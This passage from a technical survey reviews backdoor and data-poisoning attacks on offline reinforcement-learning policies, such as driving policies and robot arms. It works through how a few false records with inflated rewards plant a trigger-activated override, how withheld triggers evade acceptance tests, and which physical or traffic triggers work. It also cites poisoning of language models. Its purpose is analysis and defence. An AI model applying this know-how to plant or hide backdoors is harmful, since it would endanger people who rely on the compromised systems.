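Attack success was above 96% in three of the six games and between 23% and 31% in the other three. In Space Invaders, the policy chose the attacker's action only 23% of the time, but its return fell by 78% when the trigger appeared. This looks more like a policy-level backdoor than an action override.

Vyas and colleagues tested online RL. In offline RL, a natural equivalent would be the code that loads recorded data. If that code altered the records only as it read them, a poisoning audit of the stored files would find nothing. After training, a component between the camera and the policy could add the trigger to the input, so nobody would have to place anything on the road.

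### The attackers compared

| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Must know about the victim | Must someone influence the input in use? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: data contributor | Public data | Every field of their own records | Task and observation format | Yes | Offline RL: Gong and colleagues (policy-level) |
| Before training: dataset maintainer | The whole dataset | Any record or later version | Task and observation format | Yes | Same as for a contributor |
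| Before training: supplier of practice partners | The partner's own observations and rewards | The partner's legal moves | Rules of the shared environment | Yes, as another participant | Online RL only: Liu and colleagues |
| Before training: simulator supplier | Victim's actions and the simulated situation | Observations and the effect of some actions | Very little; not the task, rewards or algorithm | Yes | Online RL only: Rathbun and colleagues |
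| During training: training service or publisher | Everything | Everything until delivery | Whatever the customer discloses | Yes | Online RL: older reward-changing attacks. Offline RL: the method of Dai and colleagues |
| During or after training: component supplier | Data passing through the component | The same data | Which component the developer uses | Yes, though the component may be able to do it | Online RL only, during training: Vyas and colleagues |
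| After training: re-uploader | All weights | All weights | Network structure and input format | Yes | Online RL: Vyas and colleagues. Offline RL: Dai and colleagues |
| After training: insider | Whatever their job allows, often the weights | The same | Knows it already | Yes | Same as for a re-uploader |

### Whether the newer attackers are really weaker

Researchers often justify a new attack by calling earlier ones unrealistic. Vyas and colleagues describe existing methods as highly impractical outside academic settings. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) object that earlier attackers could set rewards far outside the environment's natural range. Liu and colleagues argue that anyone with so much access to the victim would no longer need a backdoor.

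A backdoor can be useful even to an attacker who has full access to the model during training. A company hired to train a car's driving policy, for example, has complete access for a few weeks and then none, because the finished car belongs to someone else. A backdoor would let the company keep some control after the contract ends. An attacker who already controls the car's computer doesn't need a backdoor, because they can steer the car directly.

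One attacker is strictly weaker than another, rather than just different, only if the second could do everything the first can. Liu and colleagues' attacker is weaker in this sense than the one in BackdooRL, an older attack on competitive games in which the attacker builds the victim's policy. In the boxing game, the older attack succeeded 93.6% of the time and theirs 91.3%, so the attack lost little effectiveness with less access. However, it works only if the victim trains against the malicious opponent. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that this opponent must track its own score and switch between behaviours, which goes slightly beyond what a plain neural network can do. The attacker would therefore have to ship extra code with the weights, and a reviewer could read that code.

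A simulator supplier has no access to rewards but can replace the victim's actions, which some reward-changing attacks don't do. The supplier has less power than a training service that runs its own simulator, and different powers from an attacker who can only edit rewards and observations. The supplier also has to get developers to use the simulator, either by writing one they prefer to the established ones or by tampering with one they already trust. Rathbun and colleagues don't consider code inspection infallible, but they recommend open-source or in-house simulators because developers can inspect the code.

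(Their attack also scored far higher than two older ones on the simulated robot tasks, but this says little about access. The older attacks were designed for lists of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous actions themselves. On Atari games, one of the two slightly outdid the new attack, and the other fell behind it in three games out of four.)

In one attack by Vyas and colleagues, the attacker supplies a tampered rollout buffer and can do almost as much as the attackers they criticise. The buffer changes observations and rewards during training, and they say it works much like TrojDRL, an older attack. The two attacks also had similar success rates in most games, including low rates in the same three. But the supplier does not have to break into the victim's own code. Their other attacker alters the weights after training, and so needs no access to training but does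 need the complete policy, which is easy to get for a public model but hard for a company's private one.

In online RL, an outsider who wants to change the victim's rewards has to get inside a running training process. Liu and colleagues therefore list the dataset attack of Gong and colleagues among those that need access to the victim's observations and rewards. But anyone who contributes to an offline dataset writes both, so this access is ordinary in offline RL, even though it looks like the most far-fetched assumption in online RL. The harder question is how large a share of the data the contributor can supply.

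For someone choosing a pretrained policy, the publisher and the re-uploader deserve the most attention. Both can fully control the weights without breaking into anything, and Dai and colleagues have shown that this control is enough to plant an action override in an offline RL policy. Attacks through simulators, practice partners and training components are a credible concern, but their success rates were measured in online RL and may not hold for offline RL.

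### What real incidents show

Vyas and colleagues cite three real cases to show that supply-chain attacks are feasible. In the torchtriton incident, a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, exploited the rules an installer uses to choose between packages with the same name. AIJacking exploits renamed accounts or projects on Hugging Face, so that a familiar name can lead to someone else's files. CVE-2024-3094, a backdoor in a compression library, could let an attacker run code remotely.

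These cases show that attackers can get malicious software into trusted channels and that familiar names are a weak guarantee of origin. A re-uploader or component supplier could use the same routes. But none of the cases involved a backdoored RL policy, so they don't show how well an override would work outside a laboratory.

The documented malicious uploads to model hubs have the same limitation, since they mostly involve executable code. Such code can benefit an attacker as soon as somebody loads the file, whereas an override does so only if the policy is deployed and somebody presents the trigger. Criminals may therefore have little reason to use overrides at present, though an attacker who wants to cause a crash or interfere with a particular fleet might have more.

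Liu and colleagues also cite an audit that found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 40% of externally sourced models. A vulnerability can be a programming mistake, so this figure is not an estimate of how many models contain backdoors.

We can't conclude from the record that published policies are free of overrides either, because scanners for malicious code would miss them. If an override made a car swerve once beside a lorry and crash, investigators who didn't know the trigger could easily mistake the crash for an ordinary failure, and it would not be recorded as an attack.

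## Why offline training can learn the override

Access to a dataset or a model helps an attacker only if training can turn a few false records into an override and leave the rest of the policy intact. Offline RL allows this because the algorithm can't check a record by trying the action in the environment. It has to learn how to respond to a rare kind of input from the few records that contain it. If an attacker wrote most of those records, the policy learns the action the attacker chose.

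### A two-row illustration

An example with invented numbers shows this for the lane-keeping car. Suppose the car has only two possible observations, an ordinary road and the same road with a small mark on a sign, and only two actions, keeping straight and steering full left. Each record's score is how many of the next ten steps the car spent in its lane. The algorithm values each action at the average score of the records that contain it, and the policy picks the action with the higher value.

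| Observation | Keep straight | Full left, honest records only | Full left, with 20 false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 9.5 (9,000 records) | 3.0 (100 records) | 3.0 (100 records) |
| Same road, marked sign | 9.5 (10 records) | 3.0 (1 record) | 9.7 (21 records) |

With unaltered data, full left is the worse action in both rows because the car leaves its lane after about three steps. The attacker then adds 20 records that combine the marked sign, full left steering and a false score of 10. The average score for that cell becomes $(1\times3+20\times10)/21\approx9.7$, so the policy now steers left when the mark appears. The ordinary row doesn't change, so tests on ordinary roads give the same results as before.

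A single real attempt at steering left at a marked sign would undo the change. If the car was out of its lane after three steps, the average would fall to $206/22\approx9.4$, and the policy would go back to keeping straight. An online learner makes such attempts throughout training, so an attacker has to keep interfering, which isn't necessary with an offline learner because it makes no attempts.

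The example also shows what the attacker needs. Say a cell holds $m$ honest records with an average score of $q_h$, the false records all have the score $q_f$, and the best other action is worth $q^*$. The false action wins once the number of false records $n$ satisfies

$$n>m\,\frac{q^*-q_h}{q_f-q^*}.$$

For the marked sign, this is $1\times6.5/0.5=13$, so 14 false records would be enough. The formula doesn't include the size of the whole dataset. The example's 20 false records are 0.2% of all the records, but 65% of those with the mark and 95% of those with both the mark and full left steering.

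The usual methods for making offline RL more reliable also make the override easier to learn, because they keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. In the original data, drivers steered full left in 1 of the 11 records containing the trigger. With the false records added, they appear to do so in 21 of 31.

Real policies are neural networks, which don't store a separate row for each input. Two camera images that differ only in a small mark are nearly the same input, so training on either one shifts the output for both. The 9,000 clean records pull the output for the marked image back towards straight, and the false ones may pull the output for the unmarked image towards left. Only experiments can show whether a network learns to respond differently to the two images. This overlap may also explain why an inexact trigger can still work. When Gong and colleagues added random noise to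 the triggered observations, the average loss of performance fell only from 31.0% to 30.4%.

### What the reward labels do

The attack in the table works because the attacker recorded a false score for full left. With the true score of 3, the average for full left would have stayed at 3.0 however many records the attacker added. To get a value-based learner to choose a particular action, an attacker has to make that action look good. Lowering the scores of good actions isn't enough because, as Gong and colleagues point out, it makes the recorded action less likely without making any particular bad action more likely.

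A sequence-model policy instead learns from the same records by predicting the recorded action. If the training loss is the squared error, the best prediction for a given input is the average of the actions recorded for it. If straight is 0 and full left is 1, the prediction for the marked sign is $21/31\approx0.68$, whether the false records have a score of 10 or 0. The car would steer about two thirds of the way to the left. To get within 0.05 of full left, the attacker would need at least 95% of the marked records to show full left. Honest records of the same situation therefore hinder this attacker more than honest rewards do.

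These models also receive the return-to-go as an input, so rewards could still affect their predictions. But if the marked records show full left at both high and low returns, the most accurate prediction for those records doesn't depend on the return.

Dai and colleagues tested this by varying the reward attached to the attacker's action while they planted an override in three sequence models. Attack success and clean-task performance followed much the same course whatever the reward was. This agrees with the training formula, though the test was fairly narrow, covering two simulated robots and one extreme target action. A result from Gong and colleagues also agrees with the formula. Behaviour cloning, which never uses rewards, lost 59.9% of its performance under the trigger when trained on poisoned data, averaged over four tasks. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which does use rewards, lost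 49.5%.

### Nine algorithms on poisoned data

Those averages come from the first broad measurement of backdoors in offline RL, by Gong and colleagues, whose final version was published in 2024. Dai and colleagues credit a 2019 study of value tables and simple linear controllers as the first to examine the problem. Gong's team changed 10% of the records in four D4RL datasets and trained nine offline algorithms on each. In three of the tasks, a simulated robot hops, runs or walks, and the fourth task is lane keeping.

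The 10% is a share of single-step records, although Dai and colleagues describe the attack as injecting trajectories. That is 200,000 records for the hopping robot, 100,000 each for the running and walking robots, and 10,000 for the driving task. At the lane-keeping car's rate of ten steps a second, 10,000 records would be less than 17 minutes of driving.

Without the trigger, the poisoned policies performed 3.4% worse on average than policies trained on clean data. Most of this loss came from the hopping robot task, where performance fell by 9.6%. The BEAR algorithm lost about 35% on that task, which Gong and colleagues think may be because its results there were unusually erratic. At poisoning rates of 20% to 40%, performance without the trigger tended to drop more.

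When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, returns fell by 63.2% in hopping, 53.9% in running, 64.7% in walking and 47.4% in driving. On the three robots, returns fell much less when the 20 triggered steps were spread over the whole run (28.3%, 12.9% and 14.9%, respectively), probably because a robot can recover more easily from a single bad step than from a long series. The results don't include an attack success rate because this was a policy-level backdoor.

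Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the algorithms they examined is immune, although two of their 36 combinations of task and algorithm look like exceptions.

In the hopping task, the 20-step trigger changed the score of an offline version of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm from online RL, by 0.4%. But SAC earned only 496 points without the trigger, compared with 3,559 for the best clean policy. It had barely learned to hop and had little performance to lose, so the small change isn't evidence that SAC resists the attack. SAC also did badly in running and driving. Its only sizeable loss from a positive score was in walking, where it fell from 756 points to 461, while the best clean policy earned 3,596. Whether a well-trained SAC policy would resist the attack remains untested.

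Implicit Q-learning (IQL) did learn the driving task, earning 420 points without the trigger and 379 with it. Gong and colleagues list this as a 9.1% loss, although their own rescaling method gives 7.3% for those two returns. When the trigger appeared at every twentieth step, IQL lost 3.9%, compared with an average of 1.3% for policies trained on clean data. These small losses are weak evidence that IQL learned the backdoor in this task. IQL is still not a safe choice, because it lost between 59% and 80% on the three robots.

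The average for driving needs a similar correction. Five of the nine driving policies scored below 50 points before any trigger appeared, compared with 440 for the best clean policy. One of the five fell from −16 to −135, which was counted in the average as a 94% loss. The four policies that had learned something lost about 34% on average, compared with 47.4% for all nine. For hopping, leaving out SAC instead raises the average loss from 63% to 71%.

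The claim holds for eight of the nine algorithms, each of which lost a large share of its return in at least one task it had learned. It doesn't hold for every task, and the effect in the driving task was smaller than the headline figure. Gong and colleagues suggest that the trigger worked less well in that task because it covered less than 1% of the camera image.

### An override in sequence-model policies

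Dai and colleagues measured action overrides directly in the Decision Transformer and two later variants, the Graph Decision Transformer and the Decision ConvFormer, on six D4RL tasks. Their attacker retrains a finished policy with ten trajectories. Averaged over all models, tasks and three target actions, attack success was 0.719 and clean-task performance was 0.914. Individual results varied widely. Each cell below gives attack success, then clean-task performance.

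| Task | Decision Transformer | Graph Decision Transformer | Decision ConvFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.362 / 0.882 | 0.508 / 0.766 | 0.931 / 0.854 |
| Running robot | 1.000 / 0.982 | 0.967 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Walking robot | 0.990 / 0.926 | 0.418 / 1.000 | 0.995 / 0.982 |
| Maze | 0.296 / 0.843 | 0.334 / 0.963 | 0.572 / 0.884 |
| Kitchen | 0.969 / 0.455 | 0.889 / 0.887 | 0.960 / 0.982 |
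| Turning a pen | 0.661 / 1.000 | 0.667 / 0.976 | 0.428 / 0.984 |

The attack's success rate depended mostly on the choice of target action. The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time when every component of the action was at its limit, about 63% when the action was drawn at random, and 55% when its components rose in even steps. In the maze, the Decision Transformer output the extreme action in 64% of tests and never output the random one.

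One likely reason is that a policy's outputs can't exceed their limits. Any strong enough push towards a limit ends there, while a moderate action needs the right value in every component. If each component independently came out right 90% of the time, an action with two components, like the car's, would succeed in 81% of tests. With the walking robot's six components the figure would be 53%, and with the 24 of the simulated hand that turns the pen it would be 8%. (For the hand, the evenly rising action may have been impossible, since its last components would lie beyond the limit. No method produced it even once.)

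For the car, full left steering is probably the easiest override to plant, and "steer 12% left and ease off the accelerator" is probably much harder. The harder kind suits an attacker who wants the car to miss its exit without anyone noticing. Average attack success is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which action the attacker wanted.

In the kitchen task, where a robot arm opens a microwave and does similar jobs, the compromised Decision Transformer kept only 45.5% of its normal performance. Its average score fell from 1.39 points to about 0.63, which was still higher than the 0.58 and 0.46 earned by clean versions of the two other models. A buyer comparing the three could therefore have ranked the compromised model first. To recognize the drop, the buyer would need a normal score for the same model, trained on the same data.

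These results describe an attacker who has access to the weights. The evidence on sequence models is more limited and less consistent for an attacker who only supplies data. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues altered 10% of the trajectories in the running and walking datasets, and a Decision Transformer-type policy then output an extreme action in 99% to 100% of tests. In another experiment, with a different trigger but the same share of altered trajectories, the attack succeeded 9% of the time on the running robot and never on the walking robot. Raising the share to 90% made the attack succeed every time on the walking robot, but the policy could then hardly walk (clean-task performance was 0.064).

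The choice of trigger seems to explain much of the difference. In a separate test of their own attack, Dai and colleagues moved the trigger to different sensor readings, and success on the running robot ranged from 0% to 92%. They also found that how strongly the model responded to a reading didn't predict whether a trigger there would work. An attacker who can't test triggers on the victim's model therefore runs a real risk of failure.

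Some of the same paper's figures for competing attacks may be wrong. In their main comparison, Dai and colleagues report an attack success of 0.328 for Gong and colleagues' method on the walking robot, the figure behind the harmonic mean of 0.000 discussed earlier. Their breakdown by poisoning rate appears to include some of the same runs, but with attack success and clean-task performance swapped. The breakdown is more plausible, because in it attack success rises and normal performance falls as the share of poisoned data grows. If it is right, the attack never worked on that robot when 10% of the data was poisoned. For one model, two competing attacks also have identical scores to three decimal places in three tasks, which looks like a copying error. These problems don't affect the results for the new attack, but they make its margin over the others uncertain.

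### Fewer records, chosen for their influence

*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026), a technical report, returned to value-based learners and halved the poisoning budget to 5% of individual records. Its attacker picks the records that should influence training most, whereas Gong and colleagues picked at random. The false actions also stay close to recorded ones, so that algorithms which penalise unfamiliar actions don't reject them.

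They tested CQL, IQL and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) on the walking, running and hopping robots. The table gives average returns.

| Task and algorithm | No trigger | Trigger every 10th step | Trigger every 50th step | Trigger for 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, CQL | 3,430 | 452 | 3,176 | 1,791 |
| Walking, IQL | 1,429 | 141 | 1,061 | 829 |
| Walking, BCQ | 2,035 | 372 | 1,518 | 1,169 |
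| Running, CQL | 4,726 | 2,873 | 4,266 | 4,371 |
| Running, IQL | 4,672 | 2,395 | 3,826 | 4,467 |
| Running, BCQ | 4,607 | 3,288 | 4,272 | 4,425 |
| Hopping, CQL | 1,941 | 33 | 1,930 | 1,256 |
| Hopping, IQL | 1,057 | 35 | 997 | 826 |
| Hopping, BCQ | 2,174 | 1,139 | 2,060 | 1,872 |

With the trigger at every tenth step, CQL lost 75% of its return on average over the three robots, IQL lost 79% and BCQ lost 53%. Zhao and colleagues regard CQL as the strongest of the three against poisoning, but BCQ lost the least with the trigger this frequent. With the trigger at every fiftieth step, the losses shrank to 6% for CQL, 17% for IQL and 13% for BCQ. For the hopping robot trained with CQL, the trigger went from causing almost total failure to having no visible effect. Someone who tested only with rare triggers could mistake the poisoned policy for a clean one.

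Zhao and colleagues measured return, though they describe their results as high attack success rates. Their attacker's action also depends on the situation, so this is a policy-level backdoor in the sense used here. Their results show that poisoning 5% of the records can plant hidden behaviour in three value-based learners, but not how precisely an attacker could choose the action. Their further tests varied the choice of records, the trigger and the false action but kept the inflated rewards, so the argument that attacks on value-based learners need those rewards still rests mainly on how the algorithms work.

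The choice of records mattered a lot in some settings. When Zhao and colleagues picked the 5% at random, the walking robot trained with CQL still earned 2,972 points with the trigger at every tenth step, compared with 452 when they used chosen records. With the trigger at every twentieth step, the scores were much closer, at 3,290 for random records and 3,166 for chosen ones.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the attack of Gong and colleagues at its original 10%, which gives a rare independent check. For the running robot with CQL, the two teams reported similar returns of 3,048 and 2,944 when the trigger appeared at every tenth step. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, Gong and colleagues measured a fall from 4,700 points to 1,710, but Zhao and colleagues measured a fall from 4,695 to only 4,576. Their results for IQL and BCQ on that robot differ in the same way. The teams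 may have used different versions of the dataset or shown the trigger differently, but neither explanation is established. The 53.9% loss for the running robot is therefore one team's result so far, and the general finding that poisoned data can plant a backdoor is better supported than any particular percentage.

### A percentage or a number of records

The figures of 10%, 5% and 0.3% measure different things, so they don't show a steady fall in the amount of data an attack needs. The first two are shares of the individual records that the victim trains on. The third is the ten trajectories used by Dai and colleagues divided by 3,318, the average number of trajectories in their six datasets. For individual tasks, the ten trajectories make up between 0.1% (the maze) and 1.7% (the kitchen) of the dataset. The attacker uses them to retrain a finished policy, so the 0.3% doesn't measure how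 much of a buyer's data could safely be false.

For an attacker who supplies data, either measure can be the relevant one, depending on how long the developer trains. Suppose $n$ of $N$ records are false and training draws $B$ records at random in each of $S$ steps. The expected number of times that training uses a false record is

$$\frac{n}{N}\,B\,S .$$

If the developer fixes the number of steps in advance, adding honest records makes training sample the false ones less often, so exposure depends on the fraction $n/N$. If the developer instead goes through the whole dataset a fixed number of times $E$, then $BS=EN$ and the expression becomes $nE$, which depends on the number of false records but not on the size of the dataset. The formula measures how often training uses the false records, but not how much the policy learns from them, since more honest records may also pull its output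 back towards normal.

Experiments on language models suggest that a backdoor's success can depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were a far smaller share of its data.

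Sequence-model policies use a method from language models, so the comparison is worth taking seriously, but it proves nothing about these policies. A backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish is more like a policy-level backdoor than like an override that must get several numbers right at once. Value-based learners differ even more from language models because they estimate future rewards as well as imitating.

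A direct test for offline RL would hold the number of false records constant while increasing the number of honest ones. None of the three attacks was tested this way. In the closest experiment, Dai and colleagues gave their attacker between 10 and 1,000 trajectories for the hopping robot. Attack success stayed roughly flat, at 0.65 with 10 trajectories and 0.61 with 1,000, while clean-task performance rose from 0.87 to 1.00. The extra trajectories made the override harder to notice but no more reliable. This experiment, too, concerns an attacker who retrains a finished policy, so it can't show how many records a data contributor would need.

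The percentage of poisoned data matters at the upper end, where poisoning begins to damage normal behaviour. With CQL, Zhao and colleagues found that doubling the poisoned share of the data from 5% to 10% cut the hopping robot's return without the trigger from 1,941 to 937, and the walking robot's from 3,430 to 2,382. An acceptance test with a reference score would catch either drop. The running robot's return hardly changed (4,726 and 4,696), so there is no single percentage above which poisoning becomes detectable.

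A developer can't set a safe limit at the lower end either, because neither figure reflects how the false records are distributed. A contributor who supplies 5 of the 5,000 drives in the car's training data controls only 0.1% of the trajectories. But if those are the only drives that pass a certain kind of sign, the contributor has supplied all the data on what to do at that sign.

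## How an override could reach deployment

A tampered policy harms nobody while it sits on a server. Before an override can make the lane-keeping car swerve, a developer has to adopt the tampered data or model, the policy has to pass its acceptance tests, and the override has to survive any later training. The trigger then has to appear while the car is on the road, and the attacker's action has to get as far as the steering. The chance that all of this happens is a product,

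$$P(\text{swerve})=P(\text{adopted})\,P(\text{passes})\,P(\text{survives})\,P(\text{triggered})\,P(\text{reaches steering}),$$

in which each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. With an invented value of one half for each, the result is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Those are poor odds against one particular company. They are better for an attacker who doesn't mind which company it is, because one published file can reach many developers. No study seems to have measured all five probabilities for a real system, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

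### Adoption

Most of the evidence that developers reuse other people's data and policies comes from robotics. Car companies have good reasons to record their own drives, since they need data from their own cameras and the streets where their cars operate. They also seem very unlikely to let a hobbyist's policy steer their cars.

Even when a company records its drives in-house, outsiders may handle the data. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), who planted overrides in simulated driving policies in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, point out that car companies routinely send recordings to outside annotation firms. Scale AI is credited with labelling trajectory data for two well-known driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet. A third, BDD100K, relied on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk.

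This answers only part of the objection. The attacker in that study can add trajectories and change the actions and rewards in them. Someone who draws boxes around pedestrians normally can't change the actions, because the steering angle comes from the car's own log. An annotator who scores how well each drive went could falsify rewards, but would still need records that contain the action the attacker wants. Whether a supplier could plant an override therefore depends on which fields it writes, which a developer can usually find out.

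### Acceptance tests

Suppose the car completes 100 test drives without a failure. (Both Gong and colleagues and Dai and colleagues score their policies over 100 episodes, so the number is realistic for research.) If the true failure rate is $p$ per drive and the drives are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ drives is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is

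$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n=100$, the bound is 2.95%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than about 3% of drives under the test conditions. This guarantee is weak even without an attacker. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000 drives, the car would need about 30,000 drives without a failure, which is 35 days of non-stop driving at 100 seconds per drive. For one in a million, it would need three million drives, or nine and a half years.

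A company with a good simulator can run that many drives, so one might think that testing only needs to be large enough. The trouble is the phrase "under the test conditions". Let $p_0$ be the rate of ordinary failures, $q$ the share of drives in which the trigger appears, and $s$ the chance that the trigger makes an otherwise successful drive fail. The overall failure rate is then

$$p=p_0+(1-p_0)\,q\,s .$$

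An attacker who withholds the trigger during testing keeps $q$ at zero. The result is then $p_0$ whether $s$ is 0, as for a clean policy, or 1, as for a policy that always crashes on the trigger, so the developer can't distinguish the two by running more drives. A developer who thought beforehand that one in 1,000 such policies had a backdoor should think the same after 30,000 flawless drives. Once the car is on sale, the attacker can raise $q$ when and where they choose.

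Testers also stage rare situations, such as a child running into the road or a tyre bursting. These tests are useful for ordinary safety, but they expose an override only if a staged situation happens to contain the trigger or something close to it.

Acceptance tests can still catch a backdoor that has damaged normal driving, provided the tester measures the right thing. On the hardest task of Chen and colleagues, a policy trained with BCQ on clean data finished every drive. The poisoned version failed in 37% of drives with no trigger present, yet its average return had fallen only from 242 to 220. A developer who looked at the return might have accepted it, while one who counted failed drives would have sent it back. (The clean policy's perfect score is a little suspicious, because the same algorithm failed in 22% of drives on the medium task.)

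### Later training and updates

Fine-tuning on a developer's own clean data may remove the override, but in tests by Gong and colleagues it recovered little of the return that policies lost when the trigger was present.

Updates also limit how long a favourable audit stays valid. In September, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, found in simulated tasks that a policy's response to a trigger can grow after someone later deletes data from its training set, so an audit holds only for the version audited. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who trained the robot fleet.)

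For the lane-keeping car, a new version means any change to the weights, whether it comes from the publisher, from retraining or from a customer's request to delete their drives. Each version has to be tested from scratch. If the developer has tested version 1 for 30,000 drives and version 2 for 100, the bound for version 2 is 3%, unless there is independent reason to think the two behave alike. A developer who retrains every week would need 52 audits a year. Developers who can't run that many could update less often, or at least record which weights each audit covered, so that nobody mistakes an old result for a current one.

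### Getting the trigger in front of the car

Delivering the trigger looks like the hardest step, and most experiments skip it. Dai and colleagues assume the attacker can deliver it. In the robot tasks of Gong and colleagues, the trigger is a set of speeds for certain body parts, which the experimenters write directly into the policy's input. In their driving task, they paste a small white patch into a corner of the camera image.

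Both triggers are hard to produce from outside the system. The speed values would appear in real sensor readings only if the robot's joints moved at exactly those speeds. The patch always sits in the same corner of the image at the same size, whereas a real sign moves across the image and grows as the car approaches. A car travelling at 20 metres per second goes from 60 metres away to 20 metres away in two seconds, which triples the sign's apparent width. Chen and colleagues add that changes in lighting can make a visual trigger unrecognisable.

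An attacker who has already broken into the car's computer could write the trigger directly. A backdoor adds little at that point, although changing a few numbers is easier to hide than faking an entire camera image.

In *UBA-ORL*, Wang and colleagues make the fullest case against physical delivery. An attacker who wants to fake a sensor reading must get past tamper-evident hardware, multiple sensors that check one another, and detectors that tend to reject physically inconsistent data. They conclude that uploading poisoned data is more reliable. That seems right for planting a backdoor, but the backdoor still needs a trigger later on. If uploaded trajectories teach a car how to react to a particular sign, that sign must still appear beside the road.

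These protections work well against faked readings, but they are weak when the trigger is a real object or movement, because the cameras and the laser scanner will then give matching readings.

### Other vehicles as the trigger

Chen and colleagues tested triggers of this kind on offline RL driving policies. The attacker's cars drove in a set pattern around the victim, whose sensors detected their positions as they would those of any other traffic. In the three patterns tested, two cars passed the victim at the same moment, one passed while another overtook, or one braked while another overtook. Each pattern could trigger either a sudden left turn or sudden braking, and the "6" in the paper's abstract refers to these combinations of pattern and action. The poisoning rate was 10% of trajectories. The attacker also supplied an equal number of additional trajectories to prevent similar traffic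 from triggering the override, so close to a fifth of the data came from the attacker.

The team trained policies with five algorithms: COptiDICE, an offline RL method for tasks with safety limits; the constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model with a similar aim; BCQ; behaviour cloning; and behaviour cloning on safe drives only. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of drives in which the car failed to reach its destination safely, first for a clean policy, then for a poisoned policy without the trigger, and last for a poisoned policy with it.

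| Policy | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 0 / 0 / 100 | 23 / 15 / 100 | 18 / 33 / 100 |
| BCQ | 0 / 0 / 69 | 22 / 28 / 83 | 0 / 37 / 78 |
| Behaviour cloning | 21 / 33 / 90 | 42 / 45 / 71 | 25 / 35 / 31 |
| Behaviour cloning, safe drives only | 23 / 35 / 92 | 44 / 48 / 73 | 27 / 36 / 71 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 10 / 15 / 73 | 34 / 32 / 69 | 22 / 34 / 65 |

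In 14 of the 15 cells, the trigger made failure much more common. The exception was behaviour cloning on the hard task, where the policy failed slightly less often with the trigger (31%) than without it (35%). Training only on safe drives did not protect the policies, because the poisoned drives also counted as safe. The constrained Decision Transformer was less affected than COptiDICE, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because it chooses its actions partly at random.

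COptiDICE's 100% failure rate came from the simplest pattern, in which two cars passed at once. When one car braked and another overtook, the left turn caused failure in 90%, 73% and 56% of drives on the three tasks, and sudden braking did so in 81%, 77% and 53%. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether some of the other figures belong to the medium or the hard task, so small differences between those two tasks mean little. All these percentages measure how often drives failed, not how often the car performed the attacker's exact action, so they are not attack success rates.

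A trigger made of ordinary traffic can also appear by accident. Chen and colleagues looked for their trigger patterns in recordings of American roads from 2005 and 2006, and found that two cars passed at the same moment in 0.13% of all passes. Their rough estimates for the other two patterns were 0.10% and 0.065%. They consider this rare enough to hide the override, and in a small test it would be. If another car passes once in each drive, 100 test drives have a 12% chance of including the simultaneous pass. But 30,000 drives on similar roads would include it about 39 times, and a fleet of 1,000 cars that other traffic passes 20 times a day each would meet it about 26 times a day. Some of those cars would crash with no attacker nearby, and somebody would probably look for a common cause. More testing in real traffic therefore helps expose triggers like this one, though not those an attacker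 can withhold completely.

The attacker can't easily make the pattern more specific. Chen and colleagues tried to tie the override to cars passing at 60 miles per hour, but it activated at anything from 25 to 80. A single passing car also worked as a trigger and caused failure in every drive on all three tasks, but any passing car would then activate the override. Patterns with more cars are rarer, but in these tests they worked less well at the same poisoning rate.

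Chen and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation. The policy received 259 numbers prepared by the simulator, including distances to nearby vehicles, so it never had to recognise a car in a raw image or laser scan. The team simulated fog by deleting 5% of the distance readings and rain by making the road slippery. On the medium task, the trigger raised COptiDICE's failure rate from 39% to 89% in fog and from 45% to 100% in rain. Real sensors have other faults, such as missing a car hidden behind a lorry. The team argues that real cars could drive the trigger patterns, since the simulated cars obeyed the physics of vehicles. This argument is convincing for the attackers' cars but less so for the victim's, because the simulator did most of the victim's perception.

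### Physical triggers on real robots

Physical triggers have worked on real machines, though not yet on a policy trained with offline RL. Rathbun and colleagues tested miniature cars and a waiter robot trained with online RL, and the newer tests use robot arms trained mostly by imitation.

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm. They altered five demonstrations, 10% of the total, so that the arm would drop an item while lifting it whenever a particular everyday workshop object lay at the edge of the camera's view. Across two tasks on both arms, the arm dropped the item in 36 of 40 runs with the object present and completed its normal task in 37 of 40 runs without it. Each combination of arm and task had only ten runs per condition, so even the best result, ten out of ten, is compatible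 with a true success rate as low as 74%, by the same calculation as for the test drives.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) attacked a vision-language-action model controlling a real robot arm by adding two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. When the trigger, an extra cup, was on the table, the arm did the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed to carry out its instructions in 72. Without the cup, it failed in 32 of 80 trials, so the trigger raised the failure rate from 40% to 90%. The paper claims only that the attack is feasible, not that it is reliable, and the results support that claim.

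The triggers in *FlowHijack* (2026) included an open drawer and a person in the background wearing a plaid shirt. The robots worked well without them but consistently failed when they were present. An employee could deliver such a trigger by accident, and an attacker would not have to smuggle anything into the room.

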